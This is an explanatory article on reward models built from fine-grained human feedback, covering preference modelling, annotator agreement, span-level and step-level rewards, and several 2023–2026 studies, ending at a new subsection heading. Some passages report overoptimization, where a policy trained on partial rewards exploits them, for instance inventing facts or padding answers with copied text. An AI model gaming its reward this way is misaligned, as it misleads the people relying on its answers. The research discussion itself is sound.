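# Reward models trained on fine-grained human feedback, and how reliable they are

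## What is a reward model, and what makes feedback fine-grained?

A reward model takes a prompt and a language model's response and outputs a number that estimates how much people would like that response. Developers train it on human judgements, then use its scores in place of human ones to tune a separate language model, because tuning requires far more scores than a team of annotators could supply. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became famous with ChatGPT in late 2022. Developers use it because nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

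In the standard version, the annotator records only that preference. Fine-grained feedback is more detailed human judgement about where a response is good or bad, in what respect, or by how much.

### From human judgements to a tuned model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still being revised, traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. Developers start with a language model that already answers questions instead of just continuing text. Teaching InstructGPT to do this took about 10,000 example answers. Developers then give the model a large set of prompts and sample several responses to each. Where they can, they sample from the model they are about to tune or a close relative, because models phrase things differently and preference data transfers imperfectly between them.

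Annotators, mostly paid workers following written guidelines, then read the responses to a prompt and either rank them or pick the better of two. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Each ranking can be broken down into preference pairs, which consist of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the preferred one. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

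The developers then fit the reward model to the pairs, which for InstructGPT came from 33,000 prompts. Last, they tune the policy, the usual name for the language model under training. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. This loop runs over thousands of batches of prompts. What it maximizes is

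$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the policy from before the tuning. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from that copy, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence is zero when the two assign the same probabilities to every response, and it grows as the policy favours text that the copy would rarely produce. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that the tuned policy produces ten times as often as the copy would has about 0.23 subtracted from its reward. Developers accept this penalty because the reward model only estimates what people want, and hard enough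 optimization finds responses that score well without being good, a problem called overoptimization.

Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. They raise the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one. The log of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and under the frozen copy, multiplied by $\beta$, then serves as the reward.

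### How comparisons become scores

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and attach a small layer that converts its internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into one number. The harder part is that the training data holds no numbers, only choices. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, bridges the gap. It assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

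$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose a reward model gives response A a reward of 1.2 and response B a reward of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is 0.69, so the model predicts that people will prefer A 69% of the time. A gap of 0 means 50%, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made:

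$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

The loss is 0.37 if the annotator chose A and 1.17 if the annotator chose B. The gradient on the gap is also more than twice as large for B (0.69 against 0.31), so surprising labels change the scores most. This is useful when those labels are right, but it also gives extra weight to mistakes and guesses.

Adding 5 to both rewards doesn't change the formula's result, so a reward of 1.2 has no meaning by itself, and comparing it with the reward of a response to another prompt is risky. A gap of 0.8 could equally mean that 69% of people firmly prefer A, that everyone leans slightly towards A but wavers, or that there was too little training data for a confident prediction.

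The loss also uses only the score at the end of the response. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) measured how this affects the scores at earlier points. Ordinary reward models of several sizes picked the preferred response 84% to 94% of the time from the complete text, but only 48% to 60% of the time from the first half of each response, which is close to chance. Half a response holds less evidence than a whole one, but that explains only part of the drop, because the largest model reached 88.9% at the halfway point once Nikulkov added training terms for the intermediate tokens. An ordinary reward model's scores are therefore useful for judging a finished response but of little use for judging its parts.

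### What one comparison leaves out

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the loss of detail with a question about the three most common gases in the earth's atmosphere. A model replies in four sentences: the atmosphere is a layer of gases that gravity holds in place; nitrogen is the most common gas in dry air; oxygen is second; carbon dioxide is third. The last sentence is false, because argon is third, and the first doesn't help answer the question.

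Now suppose an annotator compares this answer with a second one that names argon correctly but rambles for two paragraphs, and picks the second. The dataset gains one bit of information. Training on it lowers the score of the whole four-sentence answer, including the correct sentences about nitrogen and oxygen, and raises the score of the whole second answer, including the rambling. Over many thousands of pairs, a reward model may learn that annotators object more to false statements than to padding. But each pair is only weak evidence of that, and this one fits equally well with the wrong explanation that annotators like long answers. Wu and colleagues add that annotators struggle to compare long texts reliably when each text has several kinds of fault.

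The smallest addition to a bare choice between two responses is a rating of how strong the preference is. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes the scale in HelpSteer3, a public NVIDIA dataset of 40,000 comparisons, as running from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). If the gas answer is listed first, an annotator who cares mostly about the false sentence might record a 3, and one who finds the rambling nearly as bad might record a 1. Anthropic's early RLHF work collected preferences on eight levels but reduced them to binary labels for training, which Lambert says is still the most common practice.

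Attribute ratings give a response separate scores for separate qualities. HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset of about 10,000 items, has ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The gas answer would score high on coherence and low on correctness. Those ratings would show that the problem is factual, but not which sentence contains it.

Annotators show where an answer has a problem by highlighting stretches of text, called spans. Wu and colleagues asked annotators to assign every span to a category of error. In the gas answer, they would mark the opening sentence as irrelevant and the carbon dioxide sentence as false, and they would record against the answer as a whole that argon is missing. Each mark consists of a category and the tokens where the span begins and ends. Spans for irrelevance and factual error may not overlap, annotators check facts only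 in text they have not already marked as irrelevant, and missing information always counts against the entire answer. Developers can turn these marks into rewards for individual sentences.

Labels on reasoning steps do something similar for worked solutions. If the model had reasoned its way to the gas answer, it might have written that nitrogen makes up about 78% of dry air, that oxygen makes up about 21%, and that the largest part of the remaining 1% is carbon dioxide. An annotator would label each step as correct (+1), neutral (0) or incorrect (−1), and the carbon dioxide step would get a −1. A process reward model is a scorer trained on such labels. An outcome reward model is trained on one label for the final answer. Developers commonly copy that label to every token of the solution, so a wrong answer also marks the correct steps about nitrogen and oxygen as wrong. Lambert points out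 that step labels concern whether a step is correct, and a correct step can appear in a solution that is already heading the wrong way.

### Measuring agreement

The quality of all these labels depends on the annotators' judgements. In *Position*, a paper on the validity of preference data, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write that the standard pipeline assumes that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining the answers of people who disagree recovers a true signal. In their simplest example, one annotator may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Asking whether a given sentence is false leaves less room for different readings, which is one reason to hope that finer feedback is more consistent. That has to be checked, usually by measuring inter-annotator agreement.

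Percent agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to read and easy to misread, because people who guess also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and negative values are worse than chance.

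Take two annotators who judge the same 100 preference pairs, each choosing the first response half the time:

| | Annotator 2 prefers the first | Annotator 2 prefers the second |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 prefers the first | 35 | 15 |
| Annotator 1 prefers the second | 15 | 35 |

They agree on 70 pairs, so $p_o = 0.7$. By chance, both would choose the first response on a quarter of the pairs and the second on another quarter, so $p_e = 0.5$. Kappa is $(0.7 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.4$. On average, the two annotators would produce the same table if they truly agreed on 40 pairs and each tossed a coin for the other 60.

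Correcting for chance matters even more for marked errors, because most sentences contain none. If two annotators each flag 10% of sentences as false and agree on 90% of all sentences, chance agreement is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ and kappa is 0.44. By this measure, 90% agreement on error marks is barely better than 70% agreement on evenly split choices.

Krippendorff's alpha generalizes the idea to any number of annotators, to datasets in which not everyone labels everything, and to labels with an order:

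$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement. For plain categories, any mismatch counts as 1, and the table above then gives an alpha of 0.40, almost the same as kappa. For a graded scale, the analyst can square the difference, so that a 2 against a 3 counts as 1 and a −3 against a 3 counts as 36. This suits strength-of-preference labels because basic kappa would treat both mismatches alike.

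Measured agreement between annotators also depends on the unit being compared. When Wu and colleagues had two people annotate the same 300 examples, the annotators rarely marked exactly the same error spans, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error. Wu and colleagues therefore trained their reward models on sentences and parts of sentences instead of the exact spans.

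Agreement can also be low when annotators work carefully. If 69% of a population prefers A to B, as in the earlier worked example, two people drawn at random from it will agree on that pair only 57% of the time. None of these statistics measures test-retest reliability, which is whether the same person would repeat a judgement a month later. Measuring that requires having the same person judge the same items again.

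### Where human-trained reward models stand in 2026

Developers now use other sources of reward alongside human-trained reward models. In mathematics and programming, they can check an answer against a known solution or run the code against tests, without a learned scorer. For open-ended tasks, many use rubrics, which are written lists of explicit criteria. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, a language model judges a response on each criterion and a rule combines the results into one number, so the reward depends heavily on the judge's quality. Lambert estimates that a single piece of human preference data costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent.

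Reward models trained on human preferences are now left mostly with judging the general quality of conversation, for which no test suite exists. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a recent example from NVIDIA, a generative reward model. This is a language model that first writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks the pair. The data for this stage combines HelpSteer3, human votes from the public comparison site Arena, and synthetic safety examples. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which trained its scorer on the same mixture, defends the generative design by arguing that it generalizes better than a Bradley-Terry scorer and is harder for a policy to exploit. Lambert reports that generative reward models tend to score lower than ordinary ones on reward-model benchmarks. Both could be true, since these benchmarks test how well a model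 ranks a fixed set of responses, not how well it holds up under long optimization.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes a system that combines several kinds of reward. It runs code against tests and uses an AI judge to check answers in mathematics and science. For chat, NVIDIA trained a specialist model mainly by RLHF, with a generative reward model that compares each response to a fixed one from another company's model and averages the scores over a rubric. In the final phase, where one model learns from all the specialists, the chat specialist handled a substantial minority of the prompts, 20% in the first stage and 30% in the second.

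Rubrics can also come from people's preferences instead of from an expert or a language model. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) surveys methods that derive scoring criteria from human choices.

Less is known about how far this picture holds outside NVIDIA. Lambert writes that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that it is unknown how they balance human and AI feedback. Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between the two is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but more systematically biased.

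## How do marked errors in a text become rewards?

When an annotator highlights a false sentence, the developer gets an error category and the token positions where the sentence starts and ends. Reinforcement learning requires numerical rewards for new answers that no annotator has read. In 2023, Wu and colleagues used a set of small reward models, one per kind of error, to produce these rewards. Some later work still uses marked errors but drops the separate reward models.

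### From highlights to three reward models

The task was to answer ambiguous factual questions using a few Wikipedia passages supplied with each question. Wu's team first fine-tuned T5-large, a small Google language model, on 1,000 human-written answers. The model then answered about 2,850 more training questions, and 15 crowd workers marked the errors in one answer per question. The team had hand-picked these workers from about 70 submissions to a qualification test.

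Workers labeled each faulty span as irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, inconsistent with the passages, or unverifiable from them. The team merged the first three labels into a relevance category and the other two into a factual one, because only factual errors have to be checked against the passages. When an answer left out information, workers marked the passage sentences it should have used. They also wrote a corrected version of each answer. Three quarters of the answers were incomplete, and nearly half of the sub-sentences (stretches between commas or semicolons) in the training data had a relevance error.

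On the 300 examples that two workers each marked, they agreed on relevance for 83% of sub-sentences, on factual errors for 92% of sentences, and on completeness for 85% of answers. Correcting these raw percentages for chance, using the error rates in the collected data, gives rough kappa estimates of 0.66 for relevance, 0.6 for completeness and somewhere near 0.8 for facts, all well above chance. Wu and colleagues also found that workers agreed less when they compared whole answers.

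The team then trained three reward models on top of Longformer, a language model that reads long text but doesn't generate any. The relevance model receives the question and the answer, with a separator token before each sub-sentence, and classifies each sub-sentence as "error" or "no error". In training, a sub-sentence counts as an error if any part of it overlaps a worker's span, so small differences in where workers begin and end a highlight usually don't change the label. During reinforcement learning, a prediction of "no error" becomes a reward of +1 and a prediction of "error" becomes −1. The factuality model does the same for whole sentences, with the passages as extra input. Its training skips sentences that have only a relevance error, because nobody had checked the facts in them.

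Missing information has no location in the answer, so the completeness model gives the whole answer one score and learns from pairs of answers, with the Bradley-Terry loss. To build 6,821 pairs, the team sampled four new answers to each question and matched each answer to the passage sentences it drew on. They then preferred whichever answer covered more of the sentences used in the worker's corrected answer, without asking people to compare the two directly. As a baseline, the team trained an ordinary reward model on 14,981 pairs in which the same workers had picked the better answer overall.

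On held-out data, the relevance model classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly, the factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, and the completeness model ranked 70.9% of pairs correctly. The overall-preference model agreed with people's choices between whole answers 57.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues take this gap as support for the idea that judging a long answer as a whole is more ambiguous than looking for one kind of fault. That is plausible, but the figures are not closely comparable. The completeness pairs come from a mechanical count, which is probably easier to predict than people's choices. About 68% of the sentences in the factuality model's training data had no error, so a model that always answered "no error" would score around 68%, compared with the factuality model's 77.8%.

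Many of the relevance model's mistakes were on hard cases. The team checked 20 of these mistakes, and all concerned background information, which workers only sometimes marked as irrelevant. The factuality model did best on direct answers to the question, where errors mattered most. These answers contained more than 80% of the factual errors, and the model caught more than 80% of those.

### The combined reward

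The policy receives a weighted sum of the three models' scores, paid out while the answer is still in progress. The reward for token $t$ is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $k$ runs over the three reward models and $j$ over the segments that model $k$ scores. $T_j^k$ is the last token of segment $j$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that token and 0 elsewhere. $R_k$ is the model's score for the segment, and $w_k$ is the model's weight. The final term is the usual penalty, applied at each token, for drifting from the frozen copy of the policy. After a search, the team chose weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness, because all three rewards then rose during training.

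Take the question whether water boils quicker at high altitudes, which Wu and colleagues use as an illustration. The policy answers in two sentences. The first says that water takes longer to boil at high altitudes, which is false. The second says that water boils at a lower temperature there, which is true. Neither has a comma, so each sentence is also one sub-sentence. Suppose that the models classify everything correctly and that the completeness score is 1:

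| Reward arrives at | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of sentence 1 | 0.3 × (+1) = +0.3 | 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 | none | −0.2 |
| End of sentence 2 | 0.3 × (+1) = +0.3 | 0.5 × (+1) = +0.5 | 0.3 × 1 = +0.3 | +1.1 |

The answer earns 0.9 in total, before the drift penalty. Correcting the first sentence would raise the total to 1.9, with the extra 1.0 given at the end of that sentence. In the same illustration, an ordinary reward model gives the answer a single reward of −0.35 at the last token. With the team's setting of $\beta = 0.3$, the drift penalty subtracts 0.21 for each token that the policy makes twice as likely as the frozen copy does, so four such tokens cancel the 0.8 that a relevant, true sentence earns.

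The reward sits on the last token of a segment, but the mistake may lie several tokens earlier. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used here, handles this with a second network called the value model, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. Training makes a token more probable if the rewards after it exceed the prediction. A parameter $\lambda$ sets how quickly this credit fades with distance. If there is no other discounting, a surprise $n$ tokens later counts $\lambda^n$ as much. After a search, the team chose 0.95 for the fine-grained rewards and 0.99 for the ordinary one, which leaves 36% and 82% of the credit, respectively, twenty tokens back. The ordinary reward has to reach the start of the answer, so its credit must fade slowly and ends up spread over the whole answer.

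Because segment scores are added up, a true but irrelevant sentence can raise the total reward. Without commas, such a sentence gets −0.3 for relevance and +0.5 for factuality, a net gain of 0.2. With one comma, it counts as two irrelevant sub-sentences and loses 0.1 instead. The weights therefore determine how much true padding is rewarded. The team varied only the relevance weight, testing 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. At 0.4, the sentence with one comma would lose 0.3, and at 0.2 it would gain 0.1. Consistent with this, lowering the weight from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers 46% longer on average and raised the share of sentences scored as factual from 76% to 86%, while the share of sub-sentences scored as relevant fell from 64% to 43%. Wu and colleagues rightly present this as a way to customize a model for different users. It also means that the developers set the balance between brevity and detail when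 they chose the weights, since no annotator judged how to trade one against the other.

### What happens when one reward model is missing

The team also retrained the policy three times, leaving out one reward model each time. The table gives the scores on the development set. The first two columns are the percentages of segments that the reward models classified as error-free.

| Training | Relevant sub-sentences | Factual sentences | Completeness score |
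|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.07 |
| All three reward models | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 |
| Without factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 |

Without the relevance model, the policy copied large parts of the passages into its answers, which became 76% longer than with all three models. Copied text is usually true and leaves little out, so the other two models gave it high scores. Without the factuality model, the answers became 23% shorter. The policy answered directly and stopped referring to the passages, and its answers included made-up claims. When asked how much it cost to raise the wrecked cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, this version answered about $2 billion. In the passage, that is the cost of the entire disaster, including compensation and scrapping. The version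 without the relevance model recounted the whole salvage operation and gave the $2 billion figure twice.

In both cases, the quality left out of the reward fell well below its level before reinforcement learning. Training increased the other rewards at the expense of that quality. This overoptimization is easy to see because the missing part of the objective is known. The completeness model mattered least. Even without it, completeness rose slightly compared with the starting model.

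The three rewards also conflict when used together. Relevance rose quickly for the first 250 training steps and then declined, while completeness fell at first and then recovered. By the end, relevance was almost where it had started (51.6% against 51.4%), so nearly all the measured gain was in facts and completeness.

### Did the answers get better?

Scores from the reward models are weak evidence of improvement, since the policy trained on those same scores. The team therefore had the workers judge answers to 200 test questions. Answers from the fine-grained policy had fewer irrelevant passages and fewer factual errors than answers from a policy tuned on overall preferences. They were also more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, and tied in the rest. Compared with the model before reinforcement learning, the policy tuned on overall preferences also made fewer factual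 errors, but it produced more irrelevant and repetitive text.

On overall quality, workers rated the fine-grained policy's answer better for 61 of 200 questions (30.5%) and worse for 49 (24.5%), with ties on the other 90 (45%). If the two policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time, so the evidence for an overall improvement is weak. The completeness result, 39 wins against 19, is much harder to explain by chance. Still, the fine-grained policy did at least as well on overall quality, even though only the other policy was trained on overall judgements.

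A separate experiment on toxic language isolates the effect of reward timing. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continued prompts that tend to elicit offensive text, and the reward came from Perspective, a public toxicity detector trained on millions of human ratings. The ordinary version scored the finished text once, with a reward of 1 minus its toxicity. The dense version scored the text after every sentence, and the reward was the drop in toxicity since the previous score. If toxicity went from 0.1 to 0.6 and then to 0.5, the reward was −0.5 for the second sentence and +0.1 for the third. These rewards add up to the starting toxicity minus the final toxicity, so apart from a constant, both versions gave the same total reward and differed only in when they gave it.

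The dense version reduced toxicity to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the single reward and 0.192 for the untuned model. (Each figure is the highest toxicity among four samples, averaged over prompts.) Its text was also more fluent, and toxicity fell faster during training. The dense version used a weaker drift penalty (0.1, compared with 0.3 for the single reward), which tends to lower toxicity. But a weaker penalty also tends to hurt fluency, and fluency was better here, so the penalty is unlikely to explain the whole result. The experiment is evidence for dense reward but not for fine-grained human feedback, because nobody marked any spans for it.

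### Rewriting what people disliked

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) use the marks differently in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. Their annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in long answers about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers, and ticked reasons from a list (20 for liking a span, 19 for disliking one). The answers came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. On average, annotators marked 4.7 disliked spans and 0.5 liked spans per answer.

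Llama then used these comments to revise its own answer, fixing one disliked span at a time from left to right. An answer with five disliked spans becomes six successive versions, and each neighbouring pair becomes a preference pair with the later version preferred. This produced 1,303 pairs from 277 answers. The prompt also included the liked spans, but Llama did not rewrite them.

CH-Wang and colleagues train the policy on these pairs by direct alignment, without a separate reward model, so a mark never becomes an explicit number. In direct alignment, the reward of a response is the sum over its tokens of $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and training depends on the difference between the two responses' sums. Suppose the revision changes "carbon dioxide" to "argon" in the last sentence of the answer about atmospheric gases. The text before the change is identical in both versions, so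 its terms cancel exactly. Any text after the change has the same words in a slightly different context, so its terms should nearly cancel. The difference in reward therefore comes mostly from the edit. Two independently sampled answers differ almost everywhere, so the preference applies to all of their differences at once.

Such close pairs can also break the training. DPO only requires the gap between the two versions to widen, which can happen while both become less probable. When the texts are nearly identical, making one less probable easily does the same to the other. CH-Wang and colleagues saw catastrophic degeneration when they used DPO on the stepwise pairs. They tried four loss functions for each kind of pair and picked the one that did best on validation data. This was DPO for ordinary comparisons and, for all other pairs, a variant designed for contrasting revisions.

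Four people then judged 263 pairs of answers from the resulting models on 40 new prompts. The team summarized the results as Elo ratings, the system used in chess:

| Training data | Number of pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| First edit only | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original against full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
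| Stepwise edits, subsampled | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The stepwise model leads the model trained on ordinary comparisons by 169 points, which means people should prefer its answer about 73% of the time. The 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points, or from 51% to 81%, so the human judgements alone are barely enough to show a lead. The AI judge's 2,898 comparisons put the lead between 207 and 291 points. Stepwise edits lead full rewrites by only 22 points, which is not statistically significant with either judge. Most of the benefit seems to come from pairing an answer with a good revision, and breaking the revision into steps adds little that the experiment could detect.

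Highlighting spans and giving reasons added only 9% to the time annotators needed to pick a favourite from a pair of answers, raising it from 419 to 455 seconds. Presumably, most of the time goes into reading either way. Annotators barely agreed on the exact spans, a problem that also affects other span data, though they did not have to mark every flaw they saw.

No version of the experiment had Llama revise its answers without human marks, so it is unclear how much of the 169 points came from the annotators' comments and how much from training on revisions in general. CH-Wang and colleagues list replacing the human feedback with a model's own as future work. They also note that some intermediate versions may be worse than the ones before them, because a half-revised text can be inconsistent in style or purpose.

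### Labels on reasoning steps

A worked solution in mathematics is already divided into steps, and most steps are right or wrong regardless of taste. A single score for the whole solution also misleads badly. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a check of 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. In solutions with the right final answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, while in those with a wrong final answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct. A single reward for the whole response would have reinforced the wrong steps in the first group and penalized the correct steps in the second.

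In the largest early effort to have people label steps, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step*) collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to competition problems. Labellers rated each step positive, neutral or negative, and the training labels stop at the first negative one. Stopping there kept the human effort close to that of judging a whole solution. It also made step labels easier to compare with labels on whole solutions, because they add only the location of the first mistake. Labellers could see the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one method. To be hired, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test items, and the researchers kept testing them with hidden items throughout the work.

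The researchers also chose which solutions people labeled. They mostly picked ones that their current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the model must have scored at least one step in each incorrectly. In a simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

The resulting process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Three steps at 0.99, 0.98 and 0.30 give 0.29, so one doubtful step is enough to give the whole solution a low score. The product also slightly penalizes long solutions. Ten steps at 0.98 give 0.82, and twenty give 0.67. Using the lowest step probability as the score instead made little difference (77.6% of test problems solved, against 78.2% with the product).

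These percentages come from using the reward model to select solutions, not from reinforcement learning. For each of 500 problems, Lightman and colleagues had the generator write 1,860 solutions and kept the one with the highest score. On recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, with 100 solutions per problem, the process model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so the team also ran a comparison in which the large process model labelled the same data for smaller ones. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size, although the labels in this comparison came from a model rather than people.

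The process reward model could still miss a plausible mistake. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves one back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The reward model accepted the generator's solution, which counted five ways for this to happen instead of ten and gave an answer of 1/6 instead of 1/3.

Since then, most work has aimed to avoid human step labels. Commonly, a model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models trained on labels from three sources. One of the tests was ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step or recognize that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy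 on solutions with and without errors.

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Correct answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (OpenAI's data) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Finishing the solution repeatedly | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The scorer trained on human labels was clearly the best at locating errors, with less than a third of the data, but the worst at picking the best of eight solutions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models often reaching a correct answer through flawed steps, so that a scorer that overlooks those flaws does well on a test that checks only the answer. None of the three scorers beat a majority vote, which got 66.2%, so the differences between their scores on this test may not mean much. The comparison is also not perfectly controlled, because the human labels were for different solutions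 from those in the other two sets.

Human labels are therefore the most informative per solution, but a developer can compensate by using more labels and filtering them. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the AI judge and the repeated completions agreed on the position of the error. This discarded about 60% of the data and matched the AI judge's performance on ProcessBench. According to Nikulkov, their approach led to a released model with 72 billion parameters that scores 78.3 on the test. Nikulkov's own much smaller model, which gets token-level scores without step labels, reaches 44.9. An August 2026 survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, still describes automatically generated step labels as liable to lag behind human ones.

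People now often check step labels that a model has made. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a study of systems that search for documents before answering, the researchers relabelled 50 runs by hand and agreed with the labelling model on 84% of steps. An audit with a stronger AI model found high agreement on steps that state an answer (kappa 0.82), moderate agreement on search steps (0.52), and almost none on steps that only reason (0.12). Outside mathematics, whether a thought was useful does not seem to be a factual question in the way that an arithmetic error is. Human experts also supply the test data. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark of logical and scientific reasoning, three annotators looked for the first wrong step in each solution, and the benchmark kept only labels that a majority agreed on.

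### Feedback on a coding agent's work

Engineers who use a coding agent often comment on its work, usually without meaning to rate it. For example, "The height is still not restricted" is a complaint about the last change. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team turned such replies, taken from about 125,000 sessions between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant, into training data.

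In this case, a language model classifies people's replies as positive, negative or neutral about what the agent just did, so people do not mark any text themselves. Each label applies to everything the agent produced in response to the previous request. The Qwen Team calls this a span, but it is much longer than a highlighted phrase and can cover many edits and commands. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20% negative and 3.5% positive, since people tend to move on when something works. Most complaints concerned faulty execution (56.6%) or a misunderstood request (21.1%). The model labelled about 0.8% of the negative replies as unfair to the agent.

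The Qwen Team decided against training a reward model on this data. Its reasoning is that what users want is too varied to fit into a fixed scorer, and that a policy would learn to exploit the difference as it got stronger. It adapted KTO, a direct alignment method that needs only a good or bad label for each response and no pairs. The reward of a span $S$ is

$$r(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

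and its loss, up to a constant weight, is $-\sigma(\beta(r(S) - z))$ for a positive span and $-\sigma(-\beta(r(S) - z))$ for a negative one, where $z$ is a running average of span rewards. Training makes positive spans more probable relative to that average and negative spans less probable. Neutral spans get the ordinary loss for imitating text.

Because a span's reward is a sum over all its tokens, $\beta$ has to be small. If the policy makes each of 500 tokens 10% more likely than the frozen copy does, the sum is 48. With $z$ at zero and $\beta = 0.01$, the sigmoid is at 0.62 and still responds to changes, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it would be at 0.99 and nearly flat. In the experiments, raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.02 lowered the model's average score on three versions of SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, from 47.8% to 43.8%.

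On SWE-bench Verified, the span method solved 59.8% of tasks, against 54.2% for plain fine-tuning on the same sessions. On an internal Alibaba benchmark, it solved 28.1% against 14.8%. Giving positive spans slightly more weight in fine-tuning and negative spans slightly less is a simpler use of the labels, and it helped a little, averaging 44.4% over the three SWE-bench versions, compared with 41.8% for plain fine-tuning. The span method loses its advantage over this simple reweighting if $\beta$ is doubled to 0.02. Discarding the negative spans entirely lowered the average to 37.2%, which suggests that rejected work still contains a lot of competent code.

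The span method also changed how the agent behaved on tasks it couldn't solve. It made fewer pointless retries and reported more clearly what had gone wrong, and an AI judge rated its efficiency 34.5% higher and its communication 26.5% higher than after plain fine-tuning. A test suite would not have rewarded either improvement, because it records only that the task failed. The published comparisons don't show how much dividing sessions into spans contributed, because the Qwen Team did not report results for the same preference method with one label per session.

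## How do graded preferences and attribute ratings become one reward?

When annotators mark an error, a developer can attach a reward to its location in the response. Graded preferences and attribute ratings describe whole responses, and developers usually choose how to convert annotators' labels into a reward before a policy trains on them. This means deciding how large a reward gap "slightly better" represents and how to combine separate scores for correctness, coherence and verbosity into one number.

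### From "slightly better" to a reward gap

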